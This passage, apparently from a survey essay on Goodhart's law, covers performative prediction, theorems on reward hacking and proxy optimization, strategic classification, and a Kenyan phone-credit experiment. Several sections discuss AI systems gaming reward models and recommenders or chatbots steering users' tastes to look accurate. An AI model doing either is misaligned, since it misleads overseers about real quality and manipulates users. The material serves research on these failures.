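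The drop after publication remains after adjusting for a general time trend, which should account for any gradual decline in profits as trading became cheaper over these decades. Other evidence is also consistent with investors trading on the published predictors. After publication, people traded the stocks in these portfolios more, and short sellers, who bet on falling prices, focused more on the stocks predicted to do poorly. Returns fell less when the stocks were risky or expensive to trade, which made the predictor harder to exploit. A published predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same investors were trading on all the published ones.

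This is a clear but partial case of counterperformativity. About two-fifths of the original return remained after publication, and McLean and Pontiff could reject both the hypothesis that publication has no effect and the hypothesis that it eliminates the return. Morgenstern was right about the direction of the effect, at least for these forecasts, but publication did not make them worthless.

### Performative prediction

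Standard machine learning theory assumes that deploying a model does not change the distribution of the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. In the paper, θ stands for the numbers that define a model, and a function D, called the distribution map, gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that people generate once that model is in use. If a bank adopts a new credit model, for example, D(θ) describes the applicants and defaults that the bank then sees.

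Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error, or loss, of model θ on data from D. What matters to the person deploying a model is its loss on the data that it brings about, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model can be the best in two ways. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one has produced. If D never changes, the two conditions are equivalent.

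Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a signal X, which is either 1 or −1. The forecaster announces a chance of heads equal to ½ + θX and pays the squared error. The actual chance of heads depends partly on the forecast:

chance of heads = ½ + μX + εθX

Suppose the coin's own bias is μ = 0.2 and the strength of the forecast's effect is ε = 0.1. A forecaster who learned from data collected before there were any forecasts would set θ = 0.2. Once these forecasts are public, the bias becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.22, which moves the bias to 0.222, and so on. The process settles at the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.2222.

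The optimal model minimizes the average squared error with the forecast's effect included. That error is 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², or 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.8θ² with these numbers. It is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
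| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable model predicts the coin's bias exactly. The optimal model overestimates the bias but has lower error, because its overestimate makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, each round of retraining cut the distance to the stable model by a factor of ten. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in general if the data don't react too strongly. Their condition uses three quantities.

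If two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce are at most ε*d* apart, where ε is the sensitivity. The distance between two sets of data is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. The number β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when a data point moves. The number γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. When γ is high, a small change in slope can't shift the best model very far.

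Suppose the deployed model changes by *d*. The data move by at most ε*d*, the slope of the loss changes by at most βε*d*, and the best model for the new data moves by at most (εβ/γ)*d*. If ε is less than γ/β, this is smaller than *d*. Each round of retraining then produces a smaller change than the one before, and the models converge to a single stable model. After *k* rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance. If ε is above γ/β, retraining may never converge, like the forecaster who alternated between 0.2 and 0.8.

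Data don't always respond smoothly to a change in the model. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and applicants can raise their scores with effort. A perfectly rational applicant raises the score exactly to the cutoff if the loan is worth the effort, and otherwise does nothing. A tiny rise in the cutoff can then make a whole group of applicants give up at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in standard models of this kind, stable points can disappear as soon as some applicants don't behave strategically. This is the machine-learning version of a jump in R. Real applicants are less precise and less uniform, which probably makes their overall response smoother.

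### Learning and steering

The optimal coin forecaster did well partly by changing the coin. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate this from ordinary forecasting skill. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the replacement's loss on current data. People usually mean making this term small when they talk about learning. The bracket is the change in loss caused by moving the data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the word "steering" for making this change small. The equation is true by definition, but it shows that a model can reach a low loss by either learning or steering.

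In the coin example, suppose the forecaster replaces the stable model with the optimal one. The error on the current data rises from 0.2006 to 0.2014, so the new model is worse at learning. Steering then makes the coin slightly more biased and lowers the error to 0.2000, which accounts for the whole improvement.

The amounts here are tiny, but the same effect could matter a great deal on a large platform. A video service can lower its prediction error by learning what its viewers like, or by pushing them toward tastes that are easier to predict, and the error alone doesn't show which it has done. If the goal is to understand viewers, low performative risk is not a valid measure of success. Training a system directly on performative risk would reward influence, the third route to failure.

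A company's ability to steer people depends on what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power, the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by changing its algorithm in the ways being considered. A company without this power can only learn about people, not steer them. In one simple model, a monopoly has the most power, and two companies with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave. Morgenstern had already noticed that one dominant forecast would affect the economy more than several competing ones.

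### How a stable model can be the worst one

No other model beats a stable model on current data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. This did little harm in the coin example, because the stable model was nearly as good as the optimal one. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be the worst one possible.

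In a simple version of their example, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, and after deployment every data point *z* equals 0.75θ. The loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2, and lower is better. For fixed data, the best choice is θ = *z*.

The developer starts with θ = 1. The data are then 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. On these data, a model with θ = 0.75 would have a loss of −0.28, so the developer switches to it. But the data then move to 0.5625, and the actual loss is −0.14, worse than the original −0.25. The next retraining also looks like an improvement on the current data but raises the actual loss. Eventually θ reaches 0, where the model is stable and the loss is 0, the highest that any deployed model can have in this example. The best models are at the two ends of the range, and the developer started with one of them.

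This happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β (0.5 and 1 in this example). Retraining is guaranteed to converge in that range, and it converges to the worst model. Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be, but that limit is too loose here to rule anything out.

This loss is peculiar because it rewards a model for producing large values of *z*. Adding *z*²/2 turns it into an ordinary squared error, (θ − *z*)²/2. For fixed data the extra term is the same for every model, so retraining goes through the same steps and still ends at 0, but 0 is now the best model. A developer who looked only at which model does best on the latest data couldn't tell the two cases apart. Comparing the actual losses after each deployment would reveal the difference, because they keep rising under the original loss.

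A chatbot that gradually changes its raters' tastes creates the same problem. A reward model retrained on their latest ratings could predict those ratings very accurately even if the chatbot had become no more useful.

Measuring the effect of a prediction requires data in which the prediction varies separately from everything else. If a school's software gives every student with the same record the same risk score, nobody can tell from the results alone how much the record mattered and how much the score did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore stress recording the predictions along with the outcomes. Adding some randomness to the predictions can separate the two effects, but in a school or a bank this obviously harms the people who get the wrong score.

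### What later work has relaxed

The original theory assumes that people respond fully to each new model, that they respond to its exact internal numbers, and that only one organization deploys models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to do without these assumptions.

Some researchers model people as responding gradually, so that the data depend on earlier data as well as on the current model. Retraining can still converge, but under a stricter condition that also limits the influence of the earlier data. Other researchers assume that people react only to a model's outputs, which is more realistic, since few borrowers see a bank's parameters. The loss then has to curve upward only as a function of the outputs, not of the parameters, which is a much easier condition for neural networks to meet. Without any such condition,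 the guarantees are weaker. Retraining in small steps may only reach a model at which the loss on current data is nearly flat, and that model need not be the best even for those data.

With several organizations deploying models to the same population, retraining converges in some cases and behaves chaotically in others.

There is much more theory than evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording how people responded to each. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. So nobody really knows the value of ε for a credit model or a recommendation system, or whether it is below γ/β.

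Measurement is easiest when a prediction changes only the outcome and not the facts that went into it. Schools in Wisconsin use an early-warning system that estimates which students are likely to drop out, so that staff can help them. The prediction may change a student's chance of graduating, but it can't change the past grades it was based on. If the help works, some of the students marked as likely to drop out will graduate, which will make the system's predictions look less accurate.

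## Can an imperfect measure survive unlimited search?

Selection alone, with no strategic response and no influence on the standard, is simple enough to prove theorems about. Some of the results look very bad for imperfect measures, but others show that a flawed measure can keep helping no matter how extensive the search is.

### Measures that never disagree

Could a proxy leave things out and still be completely safe, meaning that raising it never lowers the true reward? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A policy is a system's rule, possibly involving chance, for choosing actions.

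The paper's first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, a 50 percent chance of cleaning the attic scores higher on that proxy than cleaning the kitchen for certain, but is worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When all policies are allowed, including random ones, any two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

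The reason is that expected reward is linear in the probabilities of outcomes. It is the sum of each outcome's reward times its probability. For example, if three outcomes have true values 0, 1 and 2 and proxy values 0, 1 and 3, the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an average true value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9 and an average proxy value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. Changing the probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 raises the true average to 1.0 but lowers the proxy average to 1.1.

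This keeps happening because the proxy and the true reward value the middle outcome differently relative to a gamble between the best and the worst. In true value, the middle outcome is worth the same as a 50 percent chance of the best, but on the proxy it is worth only a one-in-three chance. A 40 percent chance therefore beats the middle outcome on the proxy (1.2 against 1) but loses to it in true value (0.8 against 1). The two would agree on all such gambles only if the proxy placed the middle outcome exactly halfway between the other two. Matching the true reward's relative spacing for every outcome would make the proxy equivalent to the true reward. Real tasks take many steps, but a similar argument works because expected reward is still linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

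Looking only at policies that already score well does not help. Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem also holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score. In the example, moving from probabilities of 0.03, 0 and 0.97 to 0, 0.05 and 0.95 raises the true average from 1.94 to 1.95 and lowers the proxy average from 2.91 to 2.90. Safe proxies always exist for a finite list of policies. But *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the paper, explains that one can always make such a proxy by changing the true reward very slightly, without reversing any ranking on the list, and that this is unlikely to be much use in practice.

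Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from the theorem. In the three-outcome example, always producing the third outcome is the best policy under either measure, so a search that fully optimizes the proxy reaches the true optimum. The theorem guarantees that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, not that a search will encounter such a pair or lose much if it does. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts the possibility that a dishwashing robot could earn a low proxy reward by solving climate change instead, though a search for better dishwashing is unlikely to find that policy.

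*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is based on where the search ends. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the three-outcome proxy is not hackable.

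### How bad is the end point?

Searching for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a website about AI alignment, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and a typical estimate of their value is off by $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and a typical estimate is off by $100. None of the estimates is biased, but if the errors are normally distributed, the option with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about nine times in ten.

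El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the general case by writing

M = G + ξ

where *M* is the score, *G* is the goal and ξ is the error. They model optimization as throwing away everything that scores below a cutoff *m* and then raising the cutoff. They mainly track how well the score still correlates with the goal among the items that are left. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also classify cases by what happens to the goal:

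| Case | Average goal as the cutoff rises | Correlation between score and goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

Suppose first that the goal and the error are normally distributed and independent, both with an average of zero, and that the goal has variance 4 and the error variance 1. Among all items, the correlation between score and goal is 0.89. For high cutoffs, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formulas give

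average goal ≈ 4/(4 + 1) × *m* = 0.8*m*

correlation ≈ 4√5/(2*m*) ≈ 4.5/*m*

With a cutoff of 20, the remaining items average about 16 on the goal and the correlation is about 0.2. With a cutoff of 40, the average goal is about 32 and the correlation about 0.1. The correlation falls because the remaining scores lie in a narrow band just above the cutoff, where the error accounts for most of the differences in the goal. The score becomes nearly useless for choosing among the remaining items, but raising the cutoff still increases their average goal. This benign case is an instance of the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, but other kinds of independent error can do much more harm.

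Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the result to errors that correlate with the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error. Their formula implies that if goal and error are jointly normal, a positive initial correlation between score and goal is enough for selecting higher scores to keep raising the goal indefinitely.

Now replace the normal error with one that is usually small but occasionally enormous. Let the chance of an error above *x* be 1/*x*³, for any *x* above 1. This error has a variance of only 0.75, so across all items the score correlates with the goal slightly better than before, at 0.92. The results under selection are completely different:

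| Cutoff | Average goal with normal error | Average goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.3 |

An item can score 20 by having a goal value near 20 or an error near 20. The probability of a goal value that high, ten standard deviations above the average, is below one in 10²³, while the probability of an error that high is one in 8,000. Nearly everything above the cutoff is therefore an ordinary item with a huge error. As the cutoff rises, the average goal value of the items above it falls back toward zero, which is the average with no selection.

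Distributions like this, whose extremes become rare only slowly, are called heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved both patterns for broad families of distributions. If an independent error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the goal's average value returns to where it started. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

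As a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do more harm than good, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least roughly the top half. Selecting the top 1 percent would need a correlation of 0.99995, which would rule out most uses of most measures. But the rule comes from a case where the goal has a fixed maximum and the error doesn't. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a heavy tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million, compared with one in 256 under the rule.

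Researchers disagree somewhat about how bad it is for the goal to return to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart because the goal declines from its peak, but it is only weak by the 2025 definitions. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic. A commenter on an earlier essay version, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, objected that the average is just where everyone started. A co-author replied that a developer whose alignment training achieves nothing has a real problem, and that for a superintelligent system the relevant average might be the world in a random state.

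Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make that second point precise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective. The first falls over, while the second rearranges the world to suit its objective, which probably leaves little that people value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes ends up below a safety threshold between these two levels, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The result is alarming for systems that act in the world, but it has less bearing on a search through lesson plans, because the worst such a search can produce is a bad lesson plan.

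### When errors depend on the goal

All the reassuring results for unlimited search so far assume either that the error is independent of the goal or that the two are jointly normal. Neither assumption is very plausible for AI training. The tutoring metric's errors, for instance, were concentrated in repetitive lesson plans.

Kwa and colleagues show how fragile the reassuring results are with an example in which making a measure more accurate for the best items stops it from finding them. Suppose the goal is normally distributed with variance 1 and the error is normal with variance 4. If the two are independent, selecting for higher scores raises the average goal value without limit. But if the error is removed for every item whose goal value is above 1 or below −1, the average among the selected items only approaches 1 (not 0, as Kwa and colleagues state). A very high score without error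 requires a very high goal value, which is rarer than a large error on a mediocre item, so most of the selected items are mediocre.

Selecting harder on an imperfect measure can also lower the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of strong Goodhart, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to fall on the items with the lowest goal values. With one choice of their parameters, the average goal at a cutoff of *m* is about 1/*m*², so a cutoff of 10 brings it down to 0.01. A lighter-tailed error makes the decline faster in this example, so avoiding heavy tails is not a safe rule either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which selection drives the goal toward minus infinity, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Checking the measure for bias and noise, separately for good and bad items, would not reveal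 the problem.

They also ran a simulation that is a little closer to practice. A recommendation algorithm serves content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across candidate algorithms, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best candidate's was 56,539.

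Only a little evidence exists about tails in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues had one reward model score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They suspect that the errors depend on the goal, because other researchers had found that optimizing hard against reward models eventually lowers quality.

### Why the goal often rises before it falls

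*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why training on a proxy often helps at first and then hurts. The explanation doesn't rely on random error, and three outcomes are enough to illustrate it.

Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 3 and 2 and proxy values of 0, 2 and 3, so the proxy ranks the two best outcomes in the wrong order. A policy starts by producing each outcome a third of the time, with a true average of 1.67. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to take probability from the worst outcome and give most of it to the third and the rest to the second. This continues until the probabilities are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, which raises the true average to 2.4. The worst outcome now has no probability left to take, so the policy can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from the second outcome to the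 third, which eventually lowers the true average to 2.0.

All possible mixtures of three outcomes form a triangle, and each reward function corresponds to a direction across it. Here the directions for the proxy and the true reward are 38 degrees apart. When the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But when the search reaches an edge, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward. With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a shape with many flat faces. The search turns each time it meets another face, and the true reward can start falling at any of these turns.

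Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, then trained agents on each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That percentage depends on how they sampled the environments and proxies, so it doesn't tell us how often real training goes wrong. The experiments do show that the pattern can occur without specially constructed examples.

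The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. If a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain when moving freely. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within that angle of the proxy would start to fall. In the example, the gain along the edge is about 0.33 times the free gain, so the rule stops training at the edge if θ is more than about 19 degrees. A developer who correctly allows for an angle of 38 degrees stops there and keeps the true average of 2.4, while one who wrongly believes that the angle is at most 15 degrees continues and ends up at 2.0.

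In the experiments, where Karwowski and colleagues knew the angle, the rule prevented the decline every time. But because it guards against every reward function within the angle, it often stops while the actual reward is still rising. Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer's bound on the angle is too small, the rule may not prevent the decline.

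### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't tell which of the cases above they are in. Developers can't write down what they want as a formula, so they can't calculate the error in their objective or know what the error's tail looks like. For general-purpose AI, the error can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out, so Maier and colleagues regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

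The first step in Maier and colleagues' argument is too quick, because people who can't define good teaching can still recognize some of it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgments to estimate the angle between a proxy and the true reward. But such judgments mostly cover ordinary cases, and what matters is how the proxy behaves at the extremes. In the example with normal and heavy-tailed errors, the score that failed had the better correlation, and a check of 200 random items would have had less than a one-in-five chance of including an error above 10. So Maier and colleagues are probably right that ordinary validation can't locate the breaking point.

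Not every imperfect measure fails under unlimited search. If a score is never off by more than half a point on any item, the top-scoring item can be at most one point worse than the best, however long the search runs. But that half-point limit has to hold for everything the search could reach, including kinds of items that nobody has seen. Guaranteeing this is hopeless for a reward model, but more realistic for a program that checks arithmetic. The claim that strong Goodhart is the default is also weaker than it sounds. As Maier and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems cover specific distributions, and strong Goodhart in the 2025 sense requires the error to depend on the goal in a particular way.

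Developers may also be able to notice a breaking point when they reach it, if they can measure the goal on a sample of outputs during training. *Better Call Reward* proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over recent outputs, and treats a drift toward zero as a warning. This warning can be false, because in the normal case the correlation vanishes while the goal keeps improving. The paper's other statistic is probably safer. It measures how the two rewards move together in the first tenth of training, then checks whether later gains in the proxy still bring the expected gains in the true reward.

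Monitoring of this kind doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible, as Maier and colleagues fear it would be with highly capable systems. There is then a good case for stopping early. They propose stopping with a safety margin or restricting the model's size, but a margin is hard to set when nobody knows where the danger begins. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, but a developer would still have to find out what that amount is.

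## Can a measure be built so that gaming it does not pay?

In the theorems about unlimited search, a score's errors already exist and the search finds them. People who know how they will be scored can also create errors on purpose. But they do this only when the gain is worth the effort, so a scorer who knows how much effort gaming takes can predict how much of it will happen.

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification and model it as a game. The scorer first publishes a rule. Each person then changes their recorded features in whatever way gains them the most, after subtracting the money or effort the changes take, and the scorer applies the rule to the result. A good rule works well on the features people will have after they respond to it. According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in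 2016 that no known algorithm can efficiently find even a nearly optimal rule in every case, but they also gave a fast method that works under some assumptions about how much money or effort the changes take.

### When everyone games equally well

In the simplest case, the scorer can correct for gaming exactly. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, imagine a statistician who fits a linear formula to past data, collected when nobody had a reason to game it. The statistician then publishes the formula and uses it to score new people, who want high scores.

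Suppose that changing a feature by an amount *a* takes a person effort equivalent to (*c*/2)*a*² points of score, and that the feature has coefficient *b* in the formula. Each further unit of change adds *b* to the score and *ca* to the effort, so the person stops when the two are equal, at *a* = *b*/*c*. This inflates the score by *b*²/*c*. With several features, the total inflation is the sum of the squared coefficients, divided by *c*.

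With coefficients of 2 and 1 and *c* = 10, everyone raises the first feature by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. Every score goes up by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The statistician can subtract 0.5 from the formula's constant term to make the predictions as accurate as if nobody had gamed it.

Each person still does better by gaming the measure, though. Making the changes means giving up 5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.25, but refusing would mean losing 0.5. So everyone gives up 0.25 just to stay level with everyone else. Smaller coefficients would reduce this waste, but Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will not shrink them enough.

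The right correction depends on what makes gaming take more effort. If the effort depends on the percentage change in a feature, people with high values inflate them by more, and subtracting the same amount from every score cannot fix the scores. The statistician has to lower the coefficients instead. In the same example, the coefficient of 2 would have to fall to about 1.71. People would then inflate the feature by 17 percent, and since 1.71 × 1.17 is about 2, each unit of the feature's true value would again add about 2 to the score.

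All this works only if the past data are clean, the statistician knows how hard each feature is to change, and people respond as the model predicts. The exact corrections also assume that changing a given feature is equally hard for everyone, which is probably the least realistic condition.

### When some people game better than others

Suppose two students get 80 on an admissions test. One would have scored 80 without preparation, and the other would have scored 70 but had a tutor who taught test tricks. If every student had the same tutor, the college could subtract ten points from everyone. But if only some do, and the college doesn't know which, the scores have lost information that no correction can restore.

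Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what the scorer should do about this. Each person has a natural level η, which the scorer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. If the scorer puts weight β on the observed feature *x*, people respond so that

*x* = η + *m*βγ

where *m* is how easy the feature is to manipulate in general. A higher weight makes people game more, so *x* reveals less about η.

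In Frankel and Kartik's worked case, *m* is 1, and natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. With the best intercept for each weight, their formula for the average squared error reduces to (1 − β)² + β⁴:

| How the scorer chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
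| Retrain until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The weight fitted to clean data does no better than ignoring the feature. Retraining leads to a weight of 0.68, which is stable in the sense used in performative prediction, meaning that it is the best weight for the data it produces. Lowering it slightly therefore barely reduces accuracy on those data. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative, so the scores become more accurate overall.

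Sticking to the lower weight is hard. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on the new data gives 0.74. A scorer who switches to 0.74 will predict better that year, but people will expect the higher weight next time and game more. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes this harder. A college that underuses test scores while its rivals use them fully is at a disadvantage, so they expect a more competitive college sector to admit students less accurately.

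*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) extends the problem to several features. The most accurate scoring rule underweights some features to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others to keep the score right on average. In Ball's model, an intermediary combines the features into a score and someone else makes the decision. The decision-maker does better seeing only the score than seeing all the features, because hiding the features removes the temptation to rely on them too heavily.

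Underusing data isn't always right. If the ability to prepare for a test also predicts success at college, the college may want to measure that ability. Frankel and Kartik show that a scorer who cares enough about gaming ability should give the data more weight than retraining would.

### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested this approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that resembled the digital-credit apps common in Kenya, which decide whether to lend to people based on how they use their phones. Such lenders already had trouble with gaming. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and then took $30,000 in a day.

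Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. Instead, the app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income.

To predict gaming, the researchers first had to measure how hard each behavior was to manipulate. In some weeks people got the same payment however they used their phones, which showed their natural behavior. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment, sometimes negative, for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The more a behavior changed for a given payment, the lower its estimated cost parameter, the equivalent of *c* in Hennessy and Goodhart's formula. This parameter was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so the same payment per action would produce about 14 times as many extra texts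 as extra calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

People may get better at gaming a rule over time, which a short experiment could miss. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried to allow for this by holding focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behavior, and by discussing ways to do so with every participant at the start. They describe these steps in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper.

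In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it predicted to be, for example, high earners or highly intelligent. Björkegren and colleagues set a minimum payment of 50 shillings. They randomly varied whether the prediction came from a standard formula or one designed to resist manipulation, and whether people could see the formula. Those who could see it also got a calculator that showed how much they would earn if they behaved differently.

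The standard income formula added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The robust formula lowered the amount for calls to 0.542 cents and the penalty for texts sent to 0.107 cents. It also replaced texts received with a penalty of 0.121 cents on evening texts, which are harder to change.

Across all the characteristics the app guessed, people who saw the formula moved in the rewarded direction for 75 percent of the behaviors it counted. People who didn't see it managed this for only 39 percent, so their guesses about what the app wanted were often wrong. The researchers measured each formula's error as the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what it paid people and what it should have paid them:

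| Formula | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When people could see the formulas, the robust formula had an 11 percent lower error than the standard one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. Disclosing the robust formula instead resulted in an error only 9.3 percent above that of the hidden standard formula.

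This is good evidence that measuring costs in advance can help, but the formulas were weak predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence. The disclosed standard formula also held up much better than the cost model predicted, with an error of $4.64 rather than $7.78. The stakes were a few dollars a week, and a lender offering larger sums for years might face much more determined gaming.

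### Rewarding what causes the goal

The income formula rewarded calls because people with higher incomes make more of them. Presumably, making extra calls for the app didn't raise anyone's income. If those calls had brought in new customers, they would have raised incomes and wouldn't have been gaming. A feature is safe to reward, however strongly people respond, when changing it also changes the outcome it is used to predict.

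People can often raise the same feature in more than one way. Exercise improves health, but an insurer that rewards steps counted by a wristband also rewards people who strap it to a dog. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this problem in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019). In their model, people divide limited effort among activities, some of which the scorer wants to encourage, and the scorer sees only the resulting features.

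Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's exam and homework marks by 3 points each. An hour of cheating raises only the exam mark, by 4 points, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, also by 4. If only the exam counts, the student gains most by cheating. If each mark counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying raises the grade by 3 points, while an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 2. The student then gains most by studying, even though each mark is easy to game on its own.

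If cheating and copying each gained 7 points an hour, no weighting of the marks would make studying the better choice. Half an hour of each would raise both marks by 3.5 points, which beats an hour of studying however the teacher combines the marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the real obstacle, and that if any reasonable rule can get people to put effort into the right activities, a simple weighted sum can too.

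This is the closest this literature comes to a yes, because the right weights remove the incentive to game the marks. But to choose those weights, the teacher has to know how each activity affects each mark and which activities lead to learning. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* similarly derives the best scoring rule for raising people's true quality when the scorer sees only some of their features, but it assumes the formula for quality is already known.

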